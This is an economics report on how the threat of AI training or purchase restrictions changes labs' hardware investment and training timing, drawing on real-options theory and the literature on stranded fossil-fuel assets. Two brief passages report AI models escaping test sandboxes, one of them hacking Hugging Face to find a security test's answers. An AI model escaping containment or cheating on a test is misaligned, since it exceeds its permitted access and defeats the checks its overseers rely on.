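# Stranded compute risk: how the threat of restrictions on AI hardware affects lab investment and racing

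## What it means for a policy to strand AI hardware

Stranded compute risk is the risk that a government policy takes away much of the value of the hardware AI companies use to train and run their models. Companies are buying very large amounts of this hardware, partly to train models more capable than any that exist. Since the summer of 2026, several of the companies' leaders have said publicly that such training may have to slow down. If a law slows it, some owners will be unable to use their hardware for the purpose they bought it for. The prospect of such a law may matter well before one passes, because it changes how much hardware is worth buying and how soon it is worth using.

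Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that by December 2025 OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts of power. Suppose a company has just finished a cluster of that size, mainly to train its next model. A new law then forbids training anything more capable than today's models, but lets companies keep serving the models they have. The chips still work, but the company can no longer use them for their main purpose.

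Compute here means the chips used to train and run AI models, along with the data centers and power that serve them. Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. The law in the example stops training but still allows inference. The money the company paid for the cluster is a sunk cost to the extent that the company cannot get it back. Resale may not recover much, because a law that binds every AI company in a market also binds most of the likely buyers.

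The company has still not lost everything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt facility with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month from chip time once it starts running at full capacity, so a cluster twice as large might earn around $400 million. But some of the customers behind that price are themselves training models. After the law they would stop buying, other companies' training clusters would turn to inference as well, and the price of chip time would probably fall. The fraction of the hardware's value that remains after all this is the surviving share. If the cluster was worth $10 billion before the law and the surviving share is 70 percent, the law has stranded $3 billion. (These two numbers are only for illustration.)

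A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its expected life. American utilities and their regulators spoke of "stranded costs" in the 1990s, when competition threatened power plants that customers had been expected to pay off over decades. The think tank Carbon Tracker brought the idea into climate finance in its 2011 report *Unburnable Carbon*. The report compared the world's known fossil fuel reserves with the amount of carbon dioxide the world could still emit while probably keeping warming below two degrees. Only about a fifth of the reserves could be burned within that limit, yet investors were valuing energy companies as if they would sell all their reserves.

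AI hardware resembles fossil fuel reserves in that a rule could forbid the use that justifies its price. But unlike oil left in the ground, an unused chip loses value as it ages. A training chip can also usually be used for inference, whereas coal has few uses other than burning.

### Three ways for hardware to lose its value

Most AI chips will lose most of their value even if governments do nothing. Newer chips do the same work with less power, so older ones eventually aren't worth the electricity they use. Chips can also lose value because a company attracts too few customers or can't charge them enough. Policy is the third cause, and the only one considered here.

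One way to tell policy apart from the other two causes is to consider the effect of repealing the rule. Hardware stranded by the rule would recover much of its value at once, less whatever it had lost to age in the meantime, while a chip displaced by a better one would gain nothing. Because hardware ages, even a temporary rule can do permanent damage: a chip left idle for two years has two fewer years in which to earn money.

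In practice, several causes can contribute to the same loss in hardware value. A pause on training might cut demand for the newest chips, and an owner who has overbuilt might blame a regulator for losses that were coming anyway. The distinction still matters because companies can respond to policy in ways they cannot respond to ordinary wear. They can lobby over the rule, ask regulators to exempt hardware they already own, or try to finish training before the rule takes effect.

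Closure is a policy event after which some hardware can no longer be bought, or can no longer be used for frontier training (training the most capable models). The closure rate, h, is the chance per year that closure happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant closure rate of 10 percent, a cluster installed today would have about a 59 percent chance of going five years without a closure. Closure in the fifth year would cost the cluster's owner far less than closure in the first, because the chips would already have done most of their useful work.

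### The policy routes

Governments can bring about closure in several ways. These differ in which hardware they devalue, and some raise the value of installed chips.

Export controls stop companies from selling chips, or other technology, to certain buyers abroad. A buyer who is cut off keeps the chips already delivered, and these may gain value because replacements are scarce. The buyer's loss is on buildings and power connections meant for chips that will not arrive. Controls can also apply to finished models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. So a government that restricts AI may restrict inference too.

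Caps and pauses act on training directly. A pause stops it for a time, while a cap limits how large or capable a new model may be. The term now in fashion is "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. On July 23, 2026, US lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Such rules come closest to the stranded-cluster case.

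A government could instead require each company to spend at least a set share of its compute on inference. The hardware would keep earning revenue, and the company would have to repurpose only the compute it had planned to use for training beyond the permitted share. How much value survives then depends on how easily chips can switch between training and inference. OpenAI has given two rather different impressions of this. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes frontier training and high-volume inference as having different requirements for chips, networks and power. But Muppidi reported for The Information that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, told an audience to "stop talking about training versus inference" because the models are now ideally always running and always learning. Both descriptions may be true of different parts of the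 fleet. If Hoeschele's becomes the norm, hardware will hold its value better under such a rule, but inspectors will find it harder to tell which chips are training.

Finally, governments can limit where data centers go and how much power they draw. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States. Limits on new sites normally don't affect those already running, and should raise what running sites earn by restricting supply. Owners of half-built sites lose money, but a delay alone costs them less than the word "stranded" suggests. For an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life, the Carnegie team estimates that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent, and an eighteen-month delay $877 million. The loss would be larger if the site never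 got power.

### Why companies have reason to take the risk seriously

Until 2026, calls to slow AI came mainly from outside the companies that build it. On June 4 of that year, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Favaro and Clark argue that the world would be better off if it were able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. They expect Anthropic would join if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped in a way that outsiders could verify.

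A coordinated pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same terms and be able to check on each other, and someone would have to decide what starts and ends it. Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. A company that takes these conditions seriously might well conclude that a coordinated pause is years away, and might also conclude that governments under pressure will act sooner and more crudely.

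In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a security test. A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They said this was necessary because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

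More than 1,200 people signed the letter within about a day, and the count later reached 1,386. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the idea of slowing, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026).

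The signatories wanted a brake that somebody could use later, not an immediate stop, and the difference matters for the closure rate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They also disagree about what the brake should look like. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them left beside their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the labs design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

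Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved in the same direction. The day after the letter came out, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI as models grow more capable (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). He wanted to build the tools so that the government would have that option if it needed it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The same day, he said he supports legislation to slow AI development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). In September he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but said it was worth them (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). By November 30 he was calling for limits on how smart "superintelligence" may become relative to people, though he still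 thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Some AI companies have since taken steps that set back their own work, though a sceptic could say they lose nothing by merely asking for a means of slowing AI that does not exist. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped its sandbox and reached the internet. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic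 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei had earlier called for 60 days.

These steps are voluntary and short, so they don't strand any hardware. A chip that is not training for six weeks can serve customers or run experiments. But they show that the leading labs accept that training runs are sometimes stopped, which makes a legal requirement to stop easier to imagine. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try some form of pacing in the near future, and complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice. For a company deciding what to buy, that uncertainty may be as troublesome as the prospect of pacing itself. A cap on training and a freeze on new data centers would both count as slowing AI, but they would push the value of an installed cluster in opposite directions.

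In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the biggest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. They expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers this year. Much of that hardware will serve customers and would remain usable under a rule aimed at training, so these totals are better read as an upper limit on how much of one year's spending is at risk than as an estimate of it.

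### Build, use, and move before a rival

The threat of closure can affect three of a company's decisions, which are easier to understand separately because it can push them in different directions.

The first is how much to build. A company that expects closure may order fewer chips because it may not get to use them fully, or more if it thinks the rule will stop new purchases but spare old ones. It can also secure land and power first and wait to commit to chips, which are the most expensive part of a data center and typically arrive at the end of construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with chip designers may take away some of this flexibility. Waiting also costs money, as their figures for delay show.

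A company must also decide when to train on the hardware it already has, because that hardware does not fix the size or date of its training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) reports that OpenAI's total stock of compute had been growing about 2.2 times a year, and that longer construction times could slow that growth while training runs still grew fivefold a year. A lab can do this for a while by giving a single run a larger share of its chips or more time. So a company afraid of closure could sensibly respond to the same rule by both cutting its orders for 2029 and bringing forward a run planned for 2027.

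The third decision is whether to move before a rival does. A company with no rivals would weigh the chance of a restriction against the drawbacks of hurrying. A company with rivals must also consider who will be ahead when the rule takes effect, because a cap on new training may fix the order of the leaders for as long as it lasts. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. Whether an expected rule adds to that pressure depends on how much of its advantage the leader would keep once the rule takes effect.

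No single field of research covers all three. The theory of investment under uncertainty covers purchases a buyer cannot undo, and climate economists have studied whether owners of oil and coal sell faster when they expect a carbon policy. Models of competition cover firms that act early to get ahead of one another. Evidence has to come from other industries, from export controls on chips, and from what AI companies tell their investors. None of this work was meant to explain how AI labs respond to a training rule, so each piece applies only to the extent that the situations are similar.

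No published study appears to measure how the threat of restrictions changes the timing of labs' training runs, and such a study would be hard to do. Anthropic's recent delay is one of the few cases where the public knows both the old and new dates. Amodei attributes it mainly to the time needed to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the trained model. Someone who knew only the dates could not have distinguished that motive from a response to expected regulation.

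## Theory: how the risk changes what a single lab builds

Business schools usually teach that a company should invest whenever a project's expected earnings, discounted to today, are worth at least as much as the project costs. The rule works if the company can later get its money back, or if it has to decide now or never. Neither condition holds for an AI lab considering a new cluster, because the lab cannot recover most of what it paid once the chips are running, and it can usually order next year instead. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that the usual rule gives the wrong answer in this situation, because a company that commits gives up the chance to learn more first.

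Economists call this chance a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment that the company cannot undo. It is much like a call option on a share, which lets the holder buy the share at a fixed price but doesn't require it if the share falls. The threat of closure changes the value of both the chips and the option to buy them later, and these two changes can push a lab in opposite directions. Rivals make the problem harder, so we begin with a lab that has none.

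### Why waiting has value

Pindyck's example is a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300.

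But waiting a year and building only if the price goes up is worth $386 today, $86 more than building now. The company loses a year of sales but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory worth $550. The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide later. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost year of sales then outweighs the protection from waiting.

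The value of a real project keeps changing. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modeled that value as fluctuating randomly and asked how high it must climb before a company should commit. The company should wait until the value reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, where b depends on the interest rate, the project's expected growth and how much its value fluctuates. Under reasonable assumptions, they found that the project should be worth twice what it costs before the company invests.

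In an example from their 1982 working paper, a project that would exactly break even today is still worth 25 cents for every dollar it costs, only because its owner can wait for a better moment. The example assumes an interest rate of 2 percent and modest fluctuations (a variance of 0.02 a year). Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, extended this reasoning to hiring and product development as well as equipment.

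### Uncertainty and bad news

People often describe the prospect of AI regulation as "uncertainty", which can mean two different things. A lab may not know how much its chips will earn, with good surprises as likely as bad ones. It may also face a chance of closure, which can only hurt the owner of the affected hardware.

The widget factory example shows how these differ. First, if the price swing is wider, so that next year's price is $175 or $25, the average is still $100 and building now is still worth $300. But waiting is now worth $511, because the company would earn more in the good case and still wouldn't build in the bad one. More uncertainty of this kind is therefore a reason to wait.

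Now go back to the original prices and add a one-in-four chance that the government bans new widget factories next year, while letting existing ones run. Building now is still worth $300. The value of waiting drops from $386 to $290, because one time in four the company will have waited for nothing. It should build now. If the ban would also shut factories that already exist, building now is worth only $50 and waiting is still worth $290, so the company should wait. (Pindyck's example contains no ban; these are added for illustration.)

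So the same chance of a ban can speed the company up or slow it down, depending only on what happens to existing factories.

McDonald and Siegel's working paper includes a related case, in which a project's value can suddenly fall to zero, making the option to invest worthless. Like a higher interest rate, a higher chance of this fall lowers the multiple of cost that the project's value must reach before the company should invest. But the risk also lowers the project's value, so the threat of a catastrophe does not always speed up investment. Which effect is larger depends on what the risk does to the hardware itself.

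### What closure risk does to the value of hardware

Suppose a newly installed chip earns x dollars a year after running costs. For a lab that trains models, x is the value to the lab of a year of the chip's work. Earnings on new chips grow at rate μ, while each installed chip loses a fraction d of its earning power every year as it ages and competes with better ones. Closure occurs at rate h and leaves the chip with a share s of its value.

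Call the value of the chip V. Whoever owns it could have put the same money elsewhere at a return of r, so holding the chip for a year must bring in rV. The owner receives x in earnings. The chip's value changes by (μ − d)V, and on average closure takes away h(1 − s)V. Setting the return equal to the sum of these gives

rV = x + (μ − d)V − h(1 − s)V

and therefore

V = x / (r − μ + d + h(1 − s)).

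The closure rate multiplied by the share of value that closure would destroy acts exactly like extra depreciation. If the closure rate is 20 percent a year and closure would destroy half the chip's value, the owner should value the chip as if its annual depreciation rate were 10 percentage points higher.

The risk of closure lowers the value of long-lived assets proportionally more than that of short-lived ones. Suppose r is 10 percent, there is no growth, and the closure rate is 20 percent, with nothing left after closure. A chip that loses 30 percent of its earning power a year is worth 2.5 times its yearly earnings without the risk and about 1.7 times with it, a loss of one third. The value of a building that loses 5 percent a year falls from 6.7 times its yearly earnings to 2.9, a loss of 57 percent.

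Closure risk affects the two differently because the chip earns its value sooner. Without that risk, about 70 percent of the chip's value comes from its first three years, compared with 36 percent of the building's. A closure in the fourth year would therefore come after the chip had earned most of its value but while the building still had most of its value left to earn. Measuring how fast real chips lose their earning power would require their owners' accounts, but the comparison depends only on chips aging much faster than the buildings that house them.

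This complicates the strategy of securing land and power first and ordering chips late. The lab keeps its option on the chips, but it has already spent money on assets that can lose much of their value in a closure. The surviving share of these assets may also differ from that of chips. It would be higher if a hall built for AI could house other computing, and lower if new chips were banned, even if installed chips were exempt.

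### How much a chip must earn before the lab should buy it

The lab does not yet own the chip. It owns the option to buy one for a cost I, and this option pays nothing while the lab waits. Its value comes from the possibility that x will rise. If x fluctuates at random with volatility σ, and closure would end the opportunity to buy, then the value of the option, F, satisfies

(σ²/2)x²F″ + μxF′ − (r + h)F = 0.

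The first two terms are the option's expected gain from movements in x. The last is the return its owner requires, raised by h because the option might vanish. The solution has the form F = Axᵇ, where A is a constant and b is the positive root of

(σ²/2)b(b − 1) + μb − (r + h) = 0.

At the threshold, x*, the lab is indifferent between buying and waiting, so the option must be worth the same as the chip minus its cost. The two values must also rise at the same rate as x rises, or the lab could do better by buying slightly earlier or later. Together these conditions mean that the chip must be worth b/(b − 1) times its cost, which is McDonald and Siegel's multiple. Replacing the chip's value with the formula for V gives

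x* = b/(b − 1) × (r − μ + d + h(1 − s)) × I.

A higher closure rate lowers the threshold through b, because the opportunity may disappear and waiting becomes less attractive. If s is below 1, it also makes the chip worth less, which raises the threshold. Ordinary volatility only raises the threshold here. With no closure risk, increasing σ from 30 to 40 percent lifts the threshold from 0.773 to 0.952 per dollar of cost.

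The table uses the same chip as before, with r = 10 percent, μ = 0 and d = 30 percent, and sets σ at 30 percent and the cost at $1. The closure rate is 20 percent in every row except the first.

| What closure would do | Required value as a multiple of cost | Yearly earnings needed per $1 of cost (x*) |
|---|---|---|
| No closure risk | 1.93 | 0.773 |
| Stop new purchases, spare installed chips (s = 100%) | 1.47 | 0.588 |
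| Stop new purchases, leave 70% of installed value | 1.47 | 0.676 |
| Stop new purchases, leave no installed value (s = 0) | 1.47 | 0.882 |

These figures are original illustrations, not estimates for any real lab. Without the risk of restrictions, a chip would break even if it earned 40 cents a year for each dollar it cost, but the lab should wait to buy until the chip would earn 77 cents. If the lab expects a rule that would stop new purchases but spare the chips it owns, it should buy at 59 cents. If the rule would also make the chips it owns worthless, it should wait for 88 cents.

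A lab normally has a list of possible projects, some better than others. It would put off a project earning 65 cents per dollar if no restrictions were threatened, but would go ahead under the threat of a purchase ban that exempts existing hardware. A lower threshold therefore leads the lab to build more today, as well as to build earlier.

The two effects cancel at a surviving share of about 37 percent. Above that share, the risk speeds up the lab's investment, and below it, the risk slows investment down. For the building that loses 5 percent of its earning power a year, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 76 percent. A lab could therefore have reason to rush its chip orders while delaying the data center for them, though it can't run the chips without somewhere to put them.

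The crossing point also moves with the closure rate. If half the value of installed chips would survive, a closure rate of 10 percent lowers the threshold from 0.773 to 0.720. The threshold is 0.735 at a rate of 20 percent, passes its original level at a little over 30 percent, and reaches 0.809 at 40 percent. So a small risk of closure can speed up buying, while a large risk slows it down.

A lab may not know whether a future rule will exempt the chips it already has. If it finds out only when the rule takes effect, a risk-neutral lab needs to consider only the average surviving share. An even chance of keeping everything or losing everything counts as a share of 50 percent. At that share and a closure rate of 20 percent, the lab should still buy slightly sooner than it would with no threat. If it can learn the answer beforehand, say from a draft bill, waiting becomes more attractive again.

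The surviving share can exceed 100 percent, as it might for chips delivered before an export control. At 120 percent, the threshold in the example falls to 0.529.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one lab making one purchase at a fixed price. If many labs bring their orders forward at once, chip prices will rise and some of the orders will no longer be worthwhile. The formula also assumes that the hardware arrives as soon as the lab decides to buy it. If the hardware takes two years to start operating after the lab commits, a closure rate of 20 percent a year means roughly a one-in-three chance that the rule takes effect first. The lab would then care a great deal about whether an exemption for existing hardware covers a half-built site, and it would have little reason to rush a project that could not finish in time.

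In the formula, the lab also buys chips once and never replaces them. At 30 percent a year, a chip loses half its earning power in a little over two years. A real lab expects to replace its chips several times, and a ban on purchases would prevent this even if the lab could keep using every chip it had installed. Stockpiling spares would help only a little, because chips in a warehouse also become obsolete as newer designs appear elsewhere.

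Perhaps the biggest gap concerns rules that restrict training but not purchases, since closure in the table always ends the chance to buy. Under a cap on training, a lab could still buy chips for inference, but they would earn less. If installed chips keep 70 percent of their value and new ones remain on sale at the old price, the threshold is about 0.747, compared with 0.773 with no risk and 0.676 with a purchase ban. Most of the incentive to rush in this example therefore comes from losing the right to buy. A lab expecting a cap on training has much less reason to hurry its orders than one expecting a freeze on chip sales, even if both would reduce the value of its existing chips by the same amount.

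### Published models of policy risk

None of the published models is about AI hardware, but economists have studied similar choices in tax policy and renewable energy. Most of their results come from algebra and numerical examples, so they show what a well-informed firm should do and not necessarily what firms have done.

Pindyck suggests that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) found that the effect of unstable policy depends on how the policy changes. They compared a tax policy that drifts up and down continuously with one that stays fixed for a while and then jumps. When policy jumps, as it would with closure, the expectation of a switch makes delay less rewarding, and firms can end up investing sooner as policy becomes more uncertain.

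Dixit and Pindyck modeled an investment tax credit that the government might withdraw and later restore. Nagy and Kort (2018) summarize the results in *The effects of possible policy withdrawal on investment timing and investment size*. A higher chance of losing the credit lowers the threshold for investing while the credit is available, but a higher chance of getting it raises the threshold by more while it is unavailable. To get investment quickly, a government would do best to offer the credit now and promise to end it soon, with almost no chance of restoring it. Dixit and Pindyck doubted that anyone would believe such a promise.

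A lab that expects a purchase ban to last only a year or two has less reason to hurry than one that expects a permanent ban, because it can buy once the ban ends. The "pacing" proposals of 2026 often include limits that governments could later lift. If companies believe the limits could be lifted, the rush to buy should be weaker.

A tax credit is a good stand-in for a rule that affects only new purchases, because the firm receives the benefit when it invests and keeps it whatever happens afterwards. In Nagy and Kort's model, the government can withdraw the credit once, permanently, and the firm chooses both when to invest and how large a plant to build. A higher chance of withdrawal always made the firm invest earlier and build a smaller plant.

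The plant is smaller because the firm invests earlier, when demand is still weaker and supports less capacity. Nagy and Kort's numerical example has a 10 percent credit. With a withdrawal rate of one per year (an expected wait of one year), their equations give a threshold about 16 percent lower than if the credit were safe, and a plant about a quarter smaller. A later version, *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk* (Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort, 2021), also finds that the firm invests earlier "at the expense of a smaller investment size".

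The threat of a purchase ban does not necessarily lead labs to own less hardware when the ban arrives. Nagy and Kort's firm builds one plant and can never extend it, whereas a lab can place a small order now and another next year if nothing has happened. *Stepwise Green Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten, 2016) finds that building in stages is worth more to a firm than building everything at once, even though the stages cost more in total. Nagy and Kort's finding that the firm builds smaller probably applies best to parts of a data center that are hard to extend later, such as a site's power connection.

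Chronopoulos and colleagues also study a different kind of subsidy, a premium on top of the electricity price. If the government ends the premium, a firm that has already built its plant loses it too. The plant keeps part of its value because it can still sell electricity at the market price, just as a training chip can still run inference. They find that the risk of permanently losing the premium raises the incentive to invest but reduces the size of the project. As Nagy and Kort note, this holds only while the risk is fairly low. Once withdrawal becomes very likely, the firm waits, because it doesn't want to end up with a plant that no longer receives support.

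Liu, Liang and colleagues find the same reversal in *Renewable energy investment under subsidy withdrawal risk and mean-reverting electricity price*, where electricity prices tend to return to an average level. A low risk of subsidy withdrawal leads to earlier and smaller investment, and a high risk leads to later and larger investment. The earlier chip example showed a similar pattern when half the chip's value would survive.

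The closest published match to the choice between sparing and stranding installed hardware is *Market and policy risk under different renewable electricity support schemes* (Boomsma and Linnerud, 2015), which examines how investors in power projects respond when they expect a support scheme to end. The prospect slows investment if the government would cut support for existing plants as well as new ones, and speeds it up if existing plants would keep their support. Boomsma and Linnerud also conclude that the risk is especially large when the cut would apply to existing plants. The widget factory, the chip formula and this model were built for different purposes, but in all three the direction of the effect depends on whether the change applies to what is already installed.

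In all of these models, the policy change arrives at random, whatever the state of the market. But governments are more likely to restrict AI once it is more capable, which is also when chips are likely to earn the most. Pawlina and Kort (2005), in *Investment under uncertainty and policy change*, come closer to this. In their model, the government acts when conditions reach a trigger, and the firm knows only roughly where that trigger is. In their 2001 working paper, the policy change is a jump in the cost of investing, so it affects only firms that haven't invested yet.

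A little uncertainty about the trigger makes the firm invest sooner, but a lot makes it invest later. The firm in this model also learns from the government's inaction, because whenever conditions reach a new high and nothing happens, the trigger must lie higher still. Similarly, if an AI model is more capable than any before it and no restriction follows, labs could reasonably conclude that the government's limit is further off than they feared. A constant annual closure rate can't capture this learning.

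Falling hardware costs have the opposite effect. *Green capacity investment with declining cost* adds cost-reducing innovations to a model of subsidy withdrawal. A higher risk of withdrawal again leads to earlier and smaller investment, but more frequent innovations lead to later and larger investment. Chips improve quickly, so a lab that buys early to beat a restriction misses the better chips it could have bought later. The formula for x* doesn't account for this, so it probably overstates how readily a lab should rush.

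### Uncertainty in a model of AI investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy that includes spending on compute. In the model, investment in chips and research leads to more capable AI, which automates work, and the resulting economic growth pays for more investment. In the basic version, a single planner chooses how much to invest for the benefit of everyone, and knows exactly how much work AI will be able to do with any given amount of compute.

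In an optional part of the model, the planner lacks that knowledge and starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation. They are all the same up to a point, after which only one leads to full automation and the others level off. As AI systems get larger, the planner rules out the relationships that don't fit the share of tasks the systems can do, and revises its investment plans. Epoch AI says this uncertainty reduces or delays investment, partly because the planner dislikes risk, but gives no figure for the size of the effect.

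The uncertainty in *GATE* is about what compute can do, not about what a government will allow. It is closer to the widget factory's wider price swing than to a ban, so lower investment in *GATE* is weak evidence about closure risk. Pindyck's company also finds out next year's price whether or not it builds, while *GATE*'s planner finds out where automation levels off only by training larger models. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, makes the related point that uncertainty can make both a small trial and waiting more valuable for businesses that adopt AI. A lab that buys compute partly to learn whether more is worth buying has a reason to start that the standard theory of waiting leaves out.

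Users of *GATE* can also impose a cap on large training runs or a tax on hardware. But the only uncertainty in the model is about automation, so it does not show how the planner would invest if a cap were possible but not certain.

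## Theory: when to train on hardware already installed

Once a lab has installed its chips, it can no longer respond to the threat of closure by buying fewer, but it still has to decide when to train on them. Economists have studied a similar decision for almost a century. The owner of an oil well that a government might seize can either extract the oil now or leave it in the ground for later.

### Oil wells and the fear of losing them

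Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $60 and costs $10 to extract. An owner who extracts it today and invests the $50 at 10 percent will have $55 in a year, so leaving it in the ground is better only if the price rises above $65. In 1931 Harold Hotelling applied this reasoning to the whole market. If owners expected a higher price than that, they would hold oil back, and today's price would rise until they no longer cared when they sold. In the simplest case, where extraction costs nothing, the price of oil should rise at the rate of interest.

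In 1975, Ngo Van Long added the fear of nationalization. If there is a 20 percent chance that the government will seize the well within the year and pay nothing for it, the price would have to reach $78.75 to make waiting worthwhile. An owner who doesn't expect such a rise will extract now. Sinn's *Public Policies Against Global Warming* (2008) shows that a constant risk of seizure works like a higher interest rate. The owner discounts future sales at r + h instead of r, where h is the chance per year of losing the well. The owner therefore extracts faster at first, and slower later because the reserves run down sooner.

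Political risk can slow extraction as well as speed it up. Sinn discusses a 2000 study in which Bohn and Deacon found that it can slow extraction by discouraging owners from exploring for new fields and investing in equipment. However, frequent coups and constitutional changes tended to speed extraction up. Political risk can therefore reduce investment in new wells while increasing the use of old ones. Similarly, a lab might cut its chip orders but bring a training run forward.

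Sinn applied Long's reasoning to climate policy. A tax that takes the same share of an oil owner's profit every year gives the owner no reason to change when they sell. But an owner who expects the tax to rise does better to sell first. Sinn (2015) warns that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels could therefore speed up extraction today, an effect known as the green paradox.

The paradox depends on how fast the tax rises. A tax on the sale price, unlike a tax on profit, makes extraction costs larger relative to after-tax revenue, which gives the owner a reason to delay extraction. Sinn calculates that the tax speeds up extraction only if its rate grows faster than the owner's discount rate multiplied by the share of costs in the price. That share was about 15 percent for crude oil in 2006, so at a discount rate of 10 percent, a 20 percent tax would speed up extraction if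 owners expected it to exceed 20.3 percent a year later.

### Barnett's run on fossil fuel

Long's theory assumes that owners can't affect the risk they face. *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (Barnett, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, burning fossil fuel warms the planet, which makes a "transition shock" that ends fossil fuel use more likely. The chance of a shock is zero until warming reaches 1.25 degrees Celsius, grows gradually up to 1.5 degrees, and climbs steeply around 2 degrees. A single planner, acting for everyone, decides how much oil to extract from limited reserves, how much coal to produce from unlimited ones, and how much to invest in clean energy.

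Barnett compares two shocks. The first is a technological breakthrough that lets clean energy replace fossil fuels entirely. The second is a 100 percent tax on fossil fuels, which leaves the economy with only the clean energy it already has. If the shock comes after 50 years, output falls by about 4 percent with the breakthrough and about 14 percent with the tax.

A planner who expects the breakthrough extracts more oil from the start, and keeps increasing extraction as the planet warms. Barnett calls this a "run". The price of oil falls, and warming reaches about 2.05 degrees after 45 years, compared with 1.85 degrees without transition risk. By then there is about a 95 percent chance that the shock has already happened. The planner produces less coal, however, than without the risk.

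If the planner expects the tax, it instead cuts oil and coal production, which slows warming and so delays the tax. Barnett calls this a "reverse run". Warming stays near 1.5 degrees, and there is about a 75 percent chance that the shock has not happened after 45 years. Fossil fuel companies lose value in both cases.

The difference comes from the cost to the rest of the economy, since either shock makes the remaining oil worthless. If that cost is low, the planner may as well use the oil while it still has value, but a costly shock is worth delaying. When Barnett fixes the chance of a shock, so that extraction no longer affects it, the dynamic disappears and extraction shifts up by a constant amount.

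For AI, this suggests that a lab that could make good profits from inference after closure has little reason to delay it. A lab that closure would ruin has more reason to hold back, but only if it thinks its own behavior affects when governments act.

Barnett also looked for a run in oil market data. He listed events that changed the likelihood of a transition, including climate meetings and US presidential elections, and measured how the shares of exposed companies moved from ten days before each event to ten days after. He estimated how world oil production and the oil price responded. Between 2009 and 2019, news that made a transition more likely was followed by higher production and lower prices, effects that were statistically significant for almost all of the next three years. Between 1974 and 2008, the effects were weaker, faded sooner and were not significant.

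Barnett concludes that oil producers probably expect something like the technological breakthrough. The evidence fits a run, but an unrelated fall in the oil price around the time of a climate meeting could look like news about the transition, because his measure gives the most weight to companies whose shares move with that price. American shale production was also booming in those years, which raised output and lowered prices.

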